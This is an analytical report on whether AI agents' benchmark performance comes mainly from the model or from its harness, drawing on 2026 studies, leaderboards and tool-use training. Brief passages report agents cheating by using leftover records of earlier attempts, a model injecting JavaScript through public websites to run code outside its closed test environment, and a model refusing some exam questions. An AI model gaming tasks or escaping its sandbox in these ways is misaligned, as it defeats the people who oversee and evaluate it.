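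It is also unclear how much people did during the project. In an earlier run, the agents finished suspiciously fast because they had found records of previous attempts that the engineers had forgotten to delete. The engineers added protections against cheating and started again. Rabanser and colleagues point out that Google does not say what counts as human intervention, how many attempts the project took, or whether anyone had to restart or approve anything in the final run.

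They also ask whether Google fitted the harness too closely to this one task. Google reports that the same set-up produced a playable version of AlphaZero, a photo editor and a messaging app, which is some evidence against this. But Google chose those tasks too, and describes them only briefly.

Chollet's argument also applies here. Simple operating systems are common student projects, and many are available online, so the model's training data probably included several. Google raised this possibility but reported no comparison of the agents' code with existing code. Outsiders cannot make that comparison because they do not have the code, the prompts or the logs.

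Rabanser and colleagues still count the project as further evidence that agents can work for long periods without getting stuck. That conclusion is about the model and harness together, so it doesn't depend on how credit is divided between them.

### The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

In Google's project, one company made both the model and the harness, but a mathematical proof announced in November 2026 involved two companies. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), describes how PSI's research system found the proof using an unreleased model from Anthropic. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof-checking program Lean accepted it.

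The conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed in 2008, concerns how many times a computer must read its input to answer a yes-or-no question. A quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input's bits. A bit's influence is the average squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips. In PSI's example, the polynomial is 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping the fourth bit between 0 and 1 always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25, while the third bit's influence is 0.01.

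According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial varies enough, at least one bit must have a fairly large influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can then repeatedly read whichever remaining bit matters most, until the rest make little difference. On most random inputs, therefore, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. The theorem limits how often a computer reads the data, not the total time it takes, as Swayne (2026) explains in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

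Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he does not know what role PSI's harness played compared with the model. To find out, someone could run the same model in a plain harness and run an older model in PSI's system, several times each. Outsiders could do neither in November, because the model was not public and PSI had developed its system for its own use.

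Aaronson was surprised that OpenAI had not included the conjecture in the large set of mathematical results it released in October, and assumed that the company had tried to prove it. If OpenAI did try and fail, PSI might have succeeded because of its harness. But PSI also used a different model, so the comparison would not separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

Earlier mathematicians also contributed. PSI says its proof builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others, and four Stanford researchers had settled an important special case in August 2026. The proof may well have needed this work, but the published ideas were available to everyone, so they do not explain why PSI's system found the proof when others had not. Aaronson thinks people would very probably have proved the conjecture themselves within some years, in which case the AI's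 main contribution was to prove it sooner.

Credit for finding a proof is also separate from responsibility for it. According to PSI's project notes, as summarised in the Chinese news report *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (凤凰网, 2026), AI models produced the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the formal proof. David Turturean, who developed the research system, reviewed the paper and took responsibility for its correctness. Aaronson congratulated Turturean, his colleague Jim Halverson, their company and Claude.

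### Models and systems in European law

The EU's AI Act also assigns responsibility without measuring contributions. It has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems built on them. If a recruitment firm uses another company's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the model's developer has duties for the model and the firm has duties for the tool.

The rules for models took effect first, in August 2025. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU endorsed delaying the rules for systems in sensitive areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring, until December 2027. *Artificial general-purpose intelligence* attributes the delay to a lack of standards and of ways to assess systems, and concludes that the main difficulty lies in the systems people build around models.

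The delay is weak evidence for that conclusion, because there are far more uses of AI than general-purpose models, and regulators need standards for each sensitive use. The legal duties also don't depend on how credit is divided. The recruitment firm will have to make sure that its whole tool meets the rules even if the other company's model produces nearly all of the result.

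## Experiments that vary the model and the harness separately

To measure how much the model and the harness each contribute, researchers need to test the same models in the same harnesses. Most published scores don't allow this comparison. A company usually tests its newest model in the harness that suits it best, so two companies' results differ in both model and harness. Several groups have now run more systematic comparisons. One measured average harness effects of less than a point, while another found a model whose score changed by 39 points between harnesses. Much of the disagreement comes from which models and harnesses each group chose.

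### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. For most benchmarks they used a harness that other researchers had designed for that kind of task. On three benchmarks they also tried a generalist harness, which kept the same prompts and tools throughout.

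The specialised harnesses usually scored higher than the generalist one. On CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent must reproduce the results of published research, the specialised harness won 9 of 12 comparisons. On a small set of software bugs, it won 11 of 12. The generalist harness cost less in 20 of these 24 comparisons. No comparison was possible on the third benchmark, set at an airline's customer service desk, because the specialised harness's prompt contained examples from the benchmark.

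Some harnesses suited one company's models better than another's. On a web navigation benchmark, Claude models did better with Browser-Use, which automates a web browser, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171 on this benchmark and Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. But this comparison changes both the model and the harness, so it doesn't show how much of the difference in cost came from each.

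In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the leaderboard's data, which by then covered 18 models, to compare the two influences directly. They began with a regression that predicts accuracy from cost and benchmark alone:

logit(accuracy) = a + b × log(cost) + benchmark effect + error

The logit of a proportion p is log(p / (1 − p)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. This baseline had an adjusted R-squared of 0.519, so cost and benchmark accounted for about half of the variation in scores, after a small penalty for each variable used. Gundlach and colleagues then added a term for each model and measured how much the adjusted R-squared rose. It rose more when they instead added a term for each harness to the baseline. In this data, harnesses therefore explained more of the variation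 than models did.

The comparison between models and harnesses is uneven because most of the harnesses ran on only one benchmark. Each of those harnesses has a term that measures its effect on that benchmark alone, while each model has a single term for all the benchmarks it ran on. If a model is good at coding and poor at web navigation, its term cannot capture the difference. Holding cost constant may also understate the models' effect, because better models often cost more per token and the cost term can absorb part of their advantage. The result describes how much accuracy an agent delivers for its price and is weak evidence that harnesses matter more for accuracy itself.

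The largest effects were on cost. In the strongest cases, a model in a specialised harness matched its accuracy in the generalist one for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold each year, so switching harnesses in these cases would cut the price about as much as two years of better algorithms. They warn that the specialised harnesses may be too closely fitted to their benchmarks to do as well elsewhere. The difference in price also depends on the generalist harness, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

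Changing the harness often changed which model scored highest. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, pairs of models kept their relative order only 58% of the time when the harness changed, while chance alone would give 50%. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the order mostly stayed the same.

### Untangling a public leaderboard

Public leaderboards hold far more results than any one group could pay for, but few of them use the same models in several harnesses. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, measured how much this matters on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its change to the code passes tests that it could not see. Bulut's statistical model divides each result into four parts:

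log-odds of success = model + harness + pair − difficulty of the task

Across all 166 public runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in agents' ability, the harness for 38%, and the pair term for the remaining 9%. The pair term covers whatever the model and the harness do not explain separately, including their interaction and differences between repeated runs.

The harness's share is hard to trust, because 93 of the 111 models had run in only one harness. When a model and a harness appear only together, the scores don't show how much each contributed, so the method divides the credit mostly according to its built-in assumptions. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which ten models and ten harnesses overlapped. The model's share rose to 81%, and the harness's fell to 14%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks, the shares were 88% and 8%.

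These estimates are still rough. In the overlapping SWE-bench runs, the model's share could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 93%, and the harness's from 2% to 39%. Developers also submitted the full set of runs between October 2023 and September 2026, while models were improving enormously, so the runs cover a much wider range of model quality than a company faces when choosing among this month's best models.

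Harnesses mostly helped different models in similar ways, with some clear exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with an agent from the software company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with that agent, compared with 38% to 39% in two other harnesses.

### A preregistered test, and the elicitation gap

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found some of the largest harness effects in a test whose hypotheses and analysis plan he had published before collecting data. He ran five models in three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions, which require skills such as browsing the web and reading files, and gave each combination three attempts at each question.

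The baseline harness used ReAct's loop of reasoning and acting. A planner-executor harness had the model write a full plan without tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt. A three-role harness used the same model as a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% with the three-role harness, a gap of 28 points. This excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those attempts as wrong cuts the gap to 14 points, but it penalizes the planning harnesses for a fault they didn't cause. However, the fault occurred when agents fetched web pages, so excluding those attempts may have removed some of the harder ones.

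The harnesses also had different tools, as Starace acknowledges. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. For Opus, these two had almost the same estimated advantage over ReAct (1.20 and 1.29 on the log-odds scale), so some of the 28 points may come from the tools rather than from planning. Comparing the two planning harnesses with each other removes this difference in tools. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86.0% correctly with the planner-executor and 75.2% with the three-role harness, so the organisation of the work alone made a difference of almost 11 points.

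Evaluators use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between a model's measured score and what it could achieve with better prompts, tools and surrounding software. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more. Nobody knows the best possible harness for a model, so nobody can measure the whole gap. The evaluation group METR therefore treats its estimates of what agents can do as lower bounds.

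In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues studied ways to improve a model without retraining it, and asked how much extra computing power in training would have produced the same improvement. According to Gundlach and colleagues, some of the techniques were equivalent to a 10- to 100-fold increase. LATS, an agent harness that explores several possible courses of action, was equivalent to about a tenfold increase. This measure puts models and harnesses on a common scale, but the figures come from 2023 models and much simpler harnesses than today's.

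### Two large grids

The best evidence comes from studies that test every model in every harness. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models in each of five harnesses on 150 tasks. In each task, an agent received a few dozen scattered records, such as notes from several meetings, and had to sort them into folders and subfolders. The score, out of 100, measured how closely the result matched the original source's organisation.

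The models' average scores ranged from about 55 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82 for GPT-6.1 Sol, a span of 27.2 points. The average effect of each harness was between −0.7 and +0.6 points. For seven of the nine models, the choice of harness changed the score by at most 2.3 points.

Some of these small differences may be due to chance. Ou and colleagues ran one combination three times with identical settings, and the average scores differed by up to 0.4 points. On a single task, the score changed by an average of 5.9 points between runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) argues that any claim about a harness needs this kind of check, because a new harness should change the score by more than rerunning the old one would. Most published comparisons do not include this check.

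The InfoOrgBench tasks also require little from the harness. Every harness let the model list, read and move a few dozen files, and the hard part was working out which records belonged together. A harness can help or hinder the model in more ways when a job has more steps and more kinds of output.

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested seven harnesses and ten models on such jobs. A typical task asks an agent to clean sales data and write a report, or to collect documents from participants and remind those who have not sent them. Programs check each part of the finished work and give partial credit. On 274 general tasks, the best harness scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher than the worst for nine of the ten models.

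The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in a harness called OpenCode and 25.9 in one called Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. Goose has no dedicated tool for reading text files, and in the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen tried to call a nonexistent tool 69 times, almost always to read a file. Other models read the files with ordinary commands. Adding a file-reading tool to Goose might help, and so might using a model that tries another method after an error, so this failure is an interaction effect between model and harness. It explains only part of the gap, because the failed calls occurred on 33 of 261 tasks. In other runs, Qwen kept reconsidering details and never started on the files it had to produce.

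Gundlach and colleagues noticed that Claude models did exceptionally well in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, and suggested that a company might gain an advantage by training a model in the harness it sells. In the two grids, OpenAI's models showed no general advantage of this kind. GPT-6.1 Sol had its lowest InfoOrgBench score in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. On the general tasks in Harness-Bench, Codex ranked fifth or sixth out of seven for each of three GPT-5.6 models, though it ranked first for two of them on a separate set of 26 tasks with images and other media. Neither grid tested Claude models in Claude Code, so Anthropic may still have such an advantage.

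### Similar scores at different costs

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks, depending on the harness, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. Changing the harness changed the score by up to 8 points, and changing the model changed it by 4 to 10. With so few tasks, the 8-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 18 points, so the study doesn't show which matters more. Harnesses with similar scores can also use very different amounts of computing.

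Vats and Golev emphasise a much larger difference in token use. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many.

This ratio is probably far too high, most likely because Goose's total omits text that the other harnesses count. Goose's reported total averages only about 750 tokens per turn, which is hardly enough for the instructions and tool descriptions, let alone the earlier conversation. Yao and colleagues also tested Goose and OpenCode, with other models and tasks, and their figures imply about 19,000 tokens per request for Goose. In their data, OpenCode used only 1.3 times as many tokens per task as Goose and cost slightly less. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from the harness's own report, which doesn't separate input from output. They name differences in counting as one likely cause of the gap, but still consider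 the ratio robust.

Costs calculated from official prices still vary a good deal between harnesses. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 95 cents per task in the Nanobot harness and 32 cents in OpenClaw. The model completed every part of the task 25% of the time in Nanobot and 31% of the time in OpenClaw. Nanobot averaged 38 requests to the model per task, compared with 11 for OpenClaw, and some of the extra requests fetched information the agent had already seen.

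### Changing only the model

Developers have also tested successive models in the same harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a June 2026 survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues, collected such results for SWE-bench Verified. In a version of the SWE-agent harness, new models raised the share of problems solved by 24 points in less than a year, from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63.2% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 72.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4.

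The same pattern appears with mini-SWE-agent, an even simpler harness of roughly 100 lines of code that leaves most decisions to the model. Its score rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.6% with GPT-5.5, although the models did not all reason for the same length of time. With Opus 4.5, it scored within a point of OpenHands, a far more elaborate harness. Most of the improvement on this benchmark therefore did not require an elaborate harness, at least once a model could run commands and edit files.

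Changing only the harness also changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, though usually by less. Epoch AI reports differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also warns that the company hosting a model can affect its results. Some hosts cut answers short or return errors, and an evaluator who doesn't notice may blame the model or the harness. The connection fault in Starace's data had this effect.

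### Do harness effects shrink as models improve?

Better models should depend less on their harness, for two reasons. First, a strong model can work around a gap in its tools, as other models did when Goose offered no way to read a file directly. Second, preventing the same share of failures adds fewer percentage points when the success rate is already high. A harness that prevents half of all failures raises a weak model's success rate from 40% to 70%, but a strong model's only from 80% to 90%.

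The survey by Guo and colleagues seems to show such a decline, but the pattern is less regular when model versions are separated and the companies' private harnesses are left out. Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses, while those for Claude Opus ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The 33.6% came from an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the Opus figures combine Opus 4 and Opus 4.5.

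| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (later version) | 49.0% | 53.6% | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 |

The gap is widest for the weakest model and narrowest for the strongest, but it does not shrink steadily in between. The last row compares only two harnesses, and one score depended on letting the model reason for longer. With a medium amount of reasoning, Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% in that harness, which would widen the gap to 3.2 points.

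The large grids give this idea more support. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses. The rank correlation was −0.76, and still −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B. A correlation of −1 would mean that every better model varied less than the one below it. In InfoOrgBench, the weakest model had the largest gap, 5.3 points, and the strongest had a gap of 2.3. But GPT-5.6 Luna, the third weakest, had a gap of about 1 point.

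Starace had predicted this decline and tested for it. On the easier GAIA questions, with connection faults excluded, the gap between harnesses fell from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Claude Opus 4.7. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model had the largest gap. A statistical test on both sets combined rejected the prediction. Starace concludes that the elicitation gap need not shrink as models improve.

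These results make sense if a harness matters most on tasks that a model can do only with help. Opus could already answer most of the easier questions with the basic ReAct loop, so it had more room to improve on the harder ones. As models improve, a harness would then make a difference on increasingly hard tasks, and its effect on old benchmarks would shrink. The evidence for this is thin, because the pattern on the harder questions comes from three models by one company and a baseline with different tools. GPT-5.5, also a leading model, had a gap of only 6 points on the same questions.

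Harness-Bench gives another reason to doubt that harnesses will stop mattering. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score of the ten models, and that average, which includes partial credit, varied little between most harnesses. But the share of tasks in which it got every part right ranged from 23% to 32%. That difference would matter to a business that needs complete work.

### Why the studies disagree

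A study's conclusion depends heavily on the range of models it includes. In the experiment behind their binding constraint thesis, Zhang and colleagues found typical differences of about 4.3 points between harnesses and 1.5 points between models. Changing the harness reversed the order of two models in 6 of 9 comparisons. Their three models were so similar that even a small harness effect could reverse the order. In Bulut's data, which includes models from a much longer period, the order reversed in only 2 of 15 such comparisons.

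Whether the model or the harness matters more in Harness-Bench depends on which models are compared. Across all ten, the gap between models in every harness is larger than the gap between harnesses for a typical model. Among only the three GPT-5.6 models, which have similar scores, the harness usually matters more.

| Study | Models × harnesses | Gap between harnesses, same model | Gap between models, same harness |
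|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | 2 × 3 | 2 to 8 points | 4 to 10 points |
| Ou and colleagues | 9 × 5 | 1 to 5 points | 25 to 30 points |
| Yao and colleagues, all models | 10 × 7 | 5 to 39 points | 11 to 46 points |
| Yao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 models only | 3 × 7 | 5 to 7 points | 2 to 5 points |

The choice of harnesses matters just as much. Nanobot scored lowest with all three GPT-5.6 models. Without it, the gap between harnesses falls from 5–7 points to about 3. Including one poor harness can therefore roughly double the apparent importance of harnesses, while testing only popular, well-made products makes it appear smaller. Agents' Last Exam, another 2026 benchmark, tested only products of that kind. Its scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses and 16.8 points across twelve models, according to *What Does a Harness Buy?*.

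A weak baseline also makes every alternative look good. Gundlach and colleagues compared most harnesses with one generalist harness, and they note that the others would have looked far better against a baseline with no tool calls. Starace's baseline had a different set of tools from the alternatives. Neither choice is a mistake, but a gain of 28 points over one baseline doesn't show how much harnesses contribute in general.

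Some harnesses score well because their designers built them for the test. The specialised harness for CORE-Bench Hard has prompts written for reproducing research papers, which is what the benchmark requires. Those prompts are useful to someone who wants to do that task, but in Chollet's sense they are skill supplied by an engineer, and they add little to an agent's breadth. Ou and colleagues instead used one simple harness of their own and four public ones that nobody had designed for sorting records into folders, which helps explain why their harness effects were so small.

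Averages can also hide large effects in particular cases. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that the type of harness accounted for only 0.5% of the variation across about 60,000 safety benchmark results. But the harness changed one DeepSeek model's score by 47.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

Finally, the choice of harness can have a large effect on cost even when it has almost none on accuracy. In Harness-Bench, the model GLM-5.3 scored 68.7 in Claude Code and 68.6 in Codex, but each task cost 21 cents in Claude Code and 53 cents in Codex.

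## What models do without tools, and what happens when they build their own

Testing a model without tools is a simple way to find out what it can do alone. AI companies now publish some benchmark results both with and without tools, most often for Humanity's Last Exam. The exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, written to be hard for specialists and difficult to look up.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a score of 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with a search engine, a program for opening web pages, and code execution. With these tools, the model answered about 100 more questions correctly. The table adds results for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, two OpenAI models from 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview, whose scores appear on the reference page *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column shows the share of errors that disappeared when the model had tools.

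| Model | Year | No tools | With tools | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2025 | 20.3% | 24.9% | 4.6 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 10.4 | 14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

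Between o3 and Fable 5.1, the score without tools rose by about 41 points, while tools never added more than about 10. Most of the progress on this benchmark therefore came from the models. Fable 5.1 without tools also did better than GPT-6 Astra with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 57.2% for the latter, though each company ran its own tests.

The gains from tools are harder to compare because Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens per question with tools, while Fable 5.1 was limited to 1 million and could open only pages whose addresses had already come up. Anthropic also blocked websites that discuss the benchmark. The questions were chosen to resist a quick search, so the benchmark probably understates how much a search engine helps with ordinary work.

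Some of the remaining errors may come from mistakes in the benchmark's official answers, which better models or tools would probably not fix. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published evidence contradicts about 29% of the official answers.

### Mathematics without tools

An olympiad problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so it is a good test of a model without tools. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which relied heavily on other software. People translated the problems into formal languages, AlphaProof checked its proofs with Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

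A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English within the contest's time limits. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. Google gave its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on olympiad questions.

A harness can make a large difference even without tools. In an independent test on the same six problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 32% of the points, even though the testers had picked the best of 32 answers to each problem. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then ran the same model in a loop, having it write a proof, look for mistakes and revise, and it solved five of the six. The model did all the mathematics, but it needed software to make it keep checking its work.

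Code helps most when a problem has a short numerical answer. On the 2025 AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 92.7% alone and 99.5% with Python. A program can often solve such problems by trying every possibility, which doesn't work for an olympiad proof because it has to cover infinitely many cases.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level problems drawn from recent papers, with four attempts at each problem. The model got 179 of 196 attempts right without tools (91.33%) and 184 with them (93.88%), a difference that could easily be chance.

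### What a score without tools measures

A test taken without tools measures what a model can do with only its training, the question and its own written reasoning. If one model does well in dozens of subjects this way, its results can't be due to a search engine or calculator. Such results are the best evidence against the view that models merely pass questions to other software.

It is weaker evidence about how the model got the answers. The ArXivMath problems came from papers posted in June 2026, and Mythos 5.1's training data runs to the same month, so Anthropic could not rule out that the model had seen some of the papers. In Chollet's terms, a high score could still be skill that the developers produced with training data.

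A low score without tools can also be misleading. Most people would do badly at multiplying eight-digit numbers in their heads, but that is a poor guide to whether they could run a shop with a till. Few users would notice the same weakness in a model that reliably writes a line of code to do the multiplication correctly.

Removing a model's tools still leaves other software in place, such as safeguards that block certain requests about biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained network with different safeguards. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. That gap is slightly larger than the difference tools made to Fable's score on Humanity's Last Exam. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5, an earlier model, refused 9% of the exam's questions in one outside test. The model's rank on benchmarks fell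 significantly when evaluators counted refusals as failures instead of letting Claude Opus 4.8 answer in its place.

The 4.1-point gain measures only what the tools add to this particular model, not how much of the overall performance comes from the tools.

### Facts that a model cannot know

A model cannot work out today's exchange rate by reasoning alone. Without tools, every model should fail at such a task, however capable it is, so the failure does not show which model is better. Differences between models reappear when they have a working search engine.

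OpenAI's BrowseComp benchmark, from April 2025, consists of questions whose short answers are easy to check but take a long search to find. GPT-4o answered 0.6% of them without tools and 1.9% with a web browser. The reasoning model o1 answered 9.9% without a browser, presumably by remembering or deducing some answers. Deep Research, an agent built on a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained to browse, answered 51.5%.

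Deep Research needed the public web to get its result, but access to the same web raised GPT-4o's score by only 1.3 points. Deep Research could also spend far more time on each question and had been trained on tasks much like these, so the comparison does not isolate browsing skill. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was answering 91.5% of the questions.

### How skill with tools moved into the model

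The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and rewards strengthen the behavior that worked. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it had trained o3 this way to use tools and to judge when to use them. In ChatGPT, o3 could search the web, run Python and examine images while reasoning, then use the results to decide what to try next.

Suppose the training task is to find the year in which a small museum opened. The model attempts it eight times. In six attempts it guesses from memory and gets the year wrong. In the other two it searches, opens the museum's website and gets it right. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, each attempt then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus this average:

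- each successful attempt: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- each failed attempt: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

Training changes the numbers inside the model, θ, in the direction

Σᵢ Aᵢ × Σₜ ∇ log p(tokenₜ | earlier text; θ)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, and the inner sum covers every token that the model wrote in that attempt. Training makes tokens from successful attempts, including the search request, more likely and tokens from failed attempts less likely. Developers usually leave web page text out of the sum because the model did not write it. After many thousands of tasks, the model searches more often where searching has helped, without anyone having to label the right moment to search.

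A 2025 experiment called ReTool, by Jiazhan Feng and colleagues at ByteDance, compared training a model with and without a code interpreter. The model trained with the interpreter scored 67% on an earlier AIME after 400 training steps, while the one trained only on text reasoning scored 40% after 1,080. The first model could also use the interpreter during the test, so the 27-point gap reflects both access to the tool and skill in using it.

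In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of today's agents' ability to this kind of training inside AI companies. They write that a competent agent needs a harness, but that adding one to a model is not enough. They also explain that agents' skill is uneven because some work is easier to check. A program can test whether software works, so errors are found quickly and training gets a clear signal. In law, a qualified person has to judge the result, and in long-term planning there may be no correct answer to compare it with.

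Training can also reduce the number of connections developers have to build. GPT-6 Astra can use browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs through the screen, as a person does. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, contrasts this with building an API integration for every application. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

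This weakens the services view in one respect, because an agent that can operate any program with a screen depends less on someone having prepared that program for it. But Astra's training replaced only the connector to the software, and the spreadsheet still does the calculation.

### Training a model inside its own harness

A model trained to use tools gets used to the harness it was trained in, including its tool names, how it edits files and how it shortens long conversations. This may be why Qwen repeatedly called a file-reading tool that Goose did not have.

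AI companies increasingly develop models and harnesses together. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also updated Codex, its coding harness. Earlier models summarised their work whenever the context window filled up, and each summary could lose details, such as why a fix had failed. In the new Codex, Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows. The harness stores the notes, but they are useful only if the model writes down the right things and looks them up later. OpenAI also reports that Astra and the updated harness finish browser tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous combination, but further tests are needed to tell how much of the speedup comes from each.

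A more dramatic example is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that Astra scored 62.7% in the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% through an adapter for OpenAI's own interface. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

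The games need no outside information, and the adapter contains no information about them. Astra worked out the rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game, but it scored 37 points higher when the harness let it keep that work. OpenAI says the settings match real use and do not target the benchmark, which is a fair reason to prefer the higher score when describing the product. The lower score better indicates how the model will perform in software that treats every request separately.

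Even so, models can be separated from their harnesses. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, put Astra into its own harness on the day of release and reported that its software testing improved immediately. This is a customer's endorsement on OpenAI's page, so it is weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with the results in which OpenAI's models did no better in Codex than in other harnesses.

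A developer could measure the effect directly by training copies of one model in two harnesses, A and B, and testing both copies in both. Suppose the copy trained in A scores 70% in A and 62% in B, while the copy trained in B scores 60% in A and 72% in B. Each copy then beats the other by 10 points in the harness it trained in. Outsiders can rarely run this experiment, because it requires control over the training.

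### Models that write their own tools

Models also make tools, often in the middle of a task. An agent that has to rename 4,000 files usually writes a short script to do it. Models sometimes also use the tools they are given in ways that surprise the people who chose them. While preparing its tests on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic found that a model with a tool for opening any web address could use it to run code outside the closed environment. The model put its own JavaScript into requests to public websites that execute such code, so Anthropic restricted the addresses. A list of an agent's tools is therefore an unreliable guide to what the agent can do.

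The ProgramBench benchmark tests whether models can rebuild existing tools. The agent gets a program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The originals range from small utilities such as ripgrep, a modern relative of grep, to the database SQLite. The agent may not use the internet or software that reconstructs source code. In the very simple mini-SWE-agent harness, the programs Claude Fable 5.1 wrote passed 87.6% of the hidden tests on 166 rebuilding tasks.

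This makes the age of the tools somewhat less important. If a model can write much of a search utility or a database when it needs one, the existing version mostly saves time rather than adding an ability. But the original programs are open source, so the model was probably trained on the code of many of them, and it also had a working copy to imitate. Designing SQLite without any example of a database would be a much harder test.

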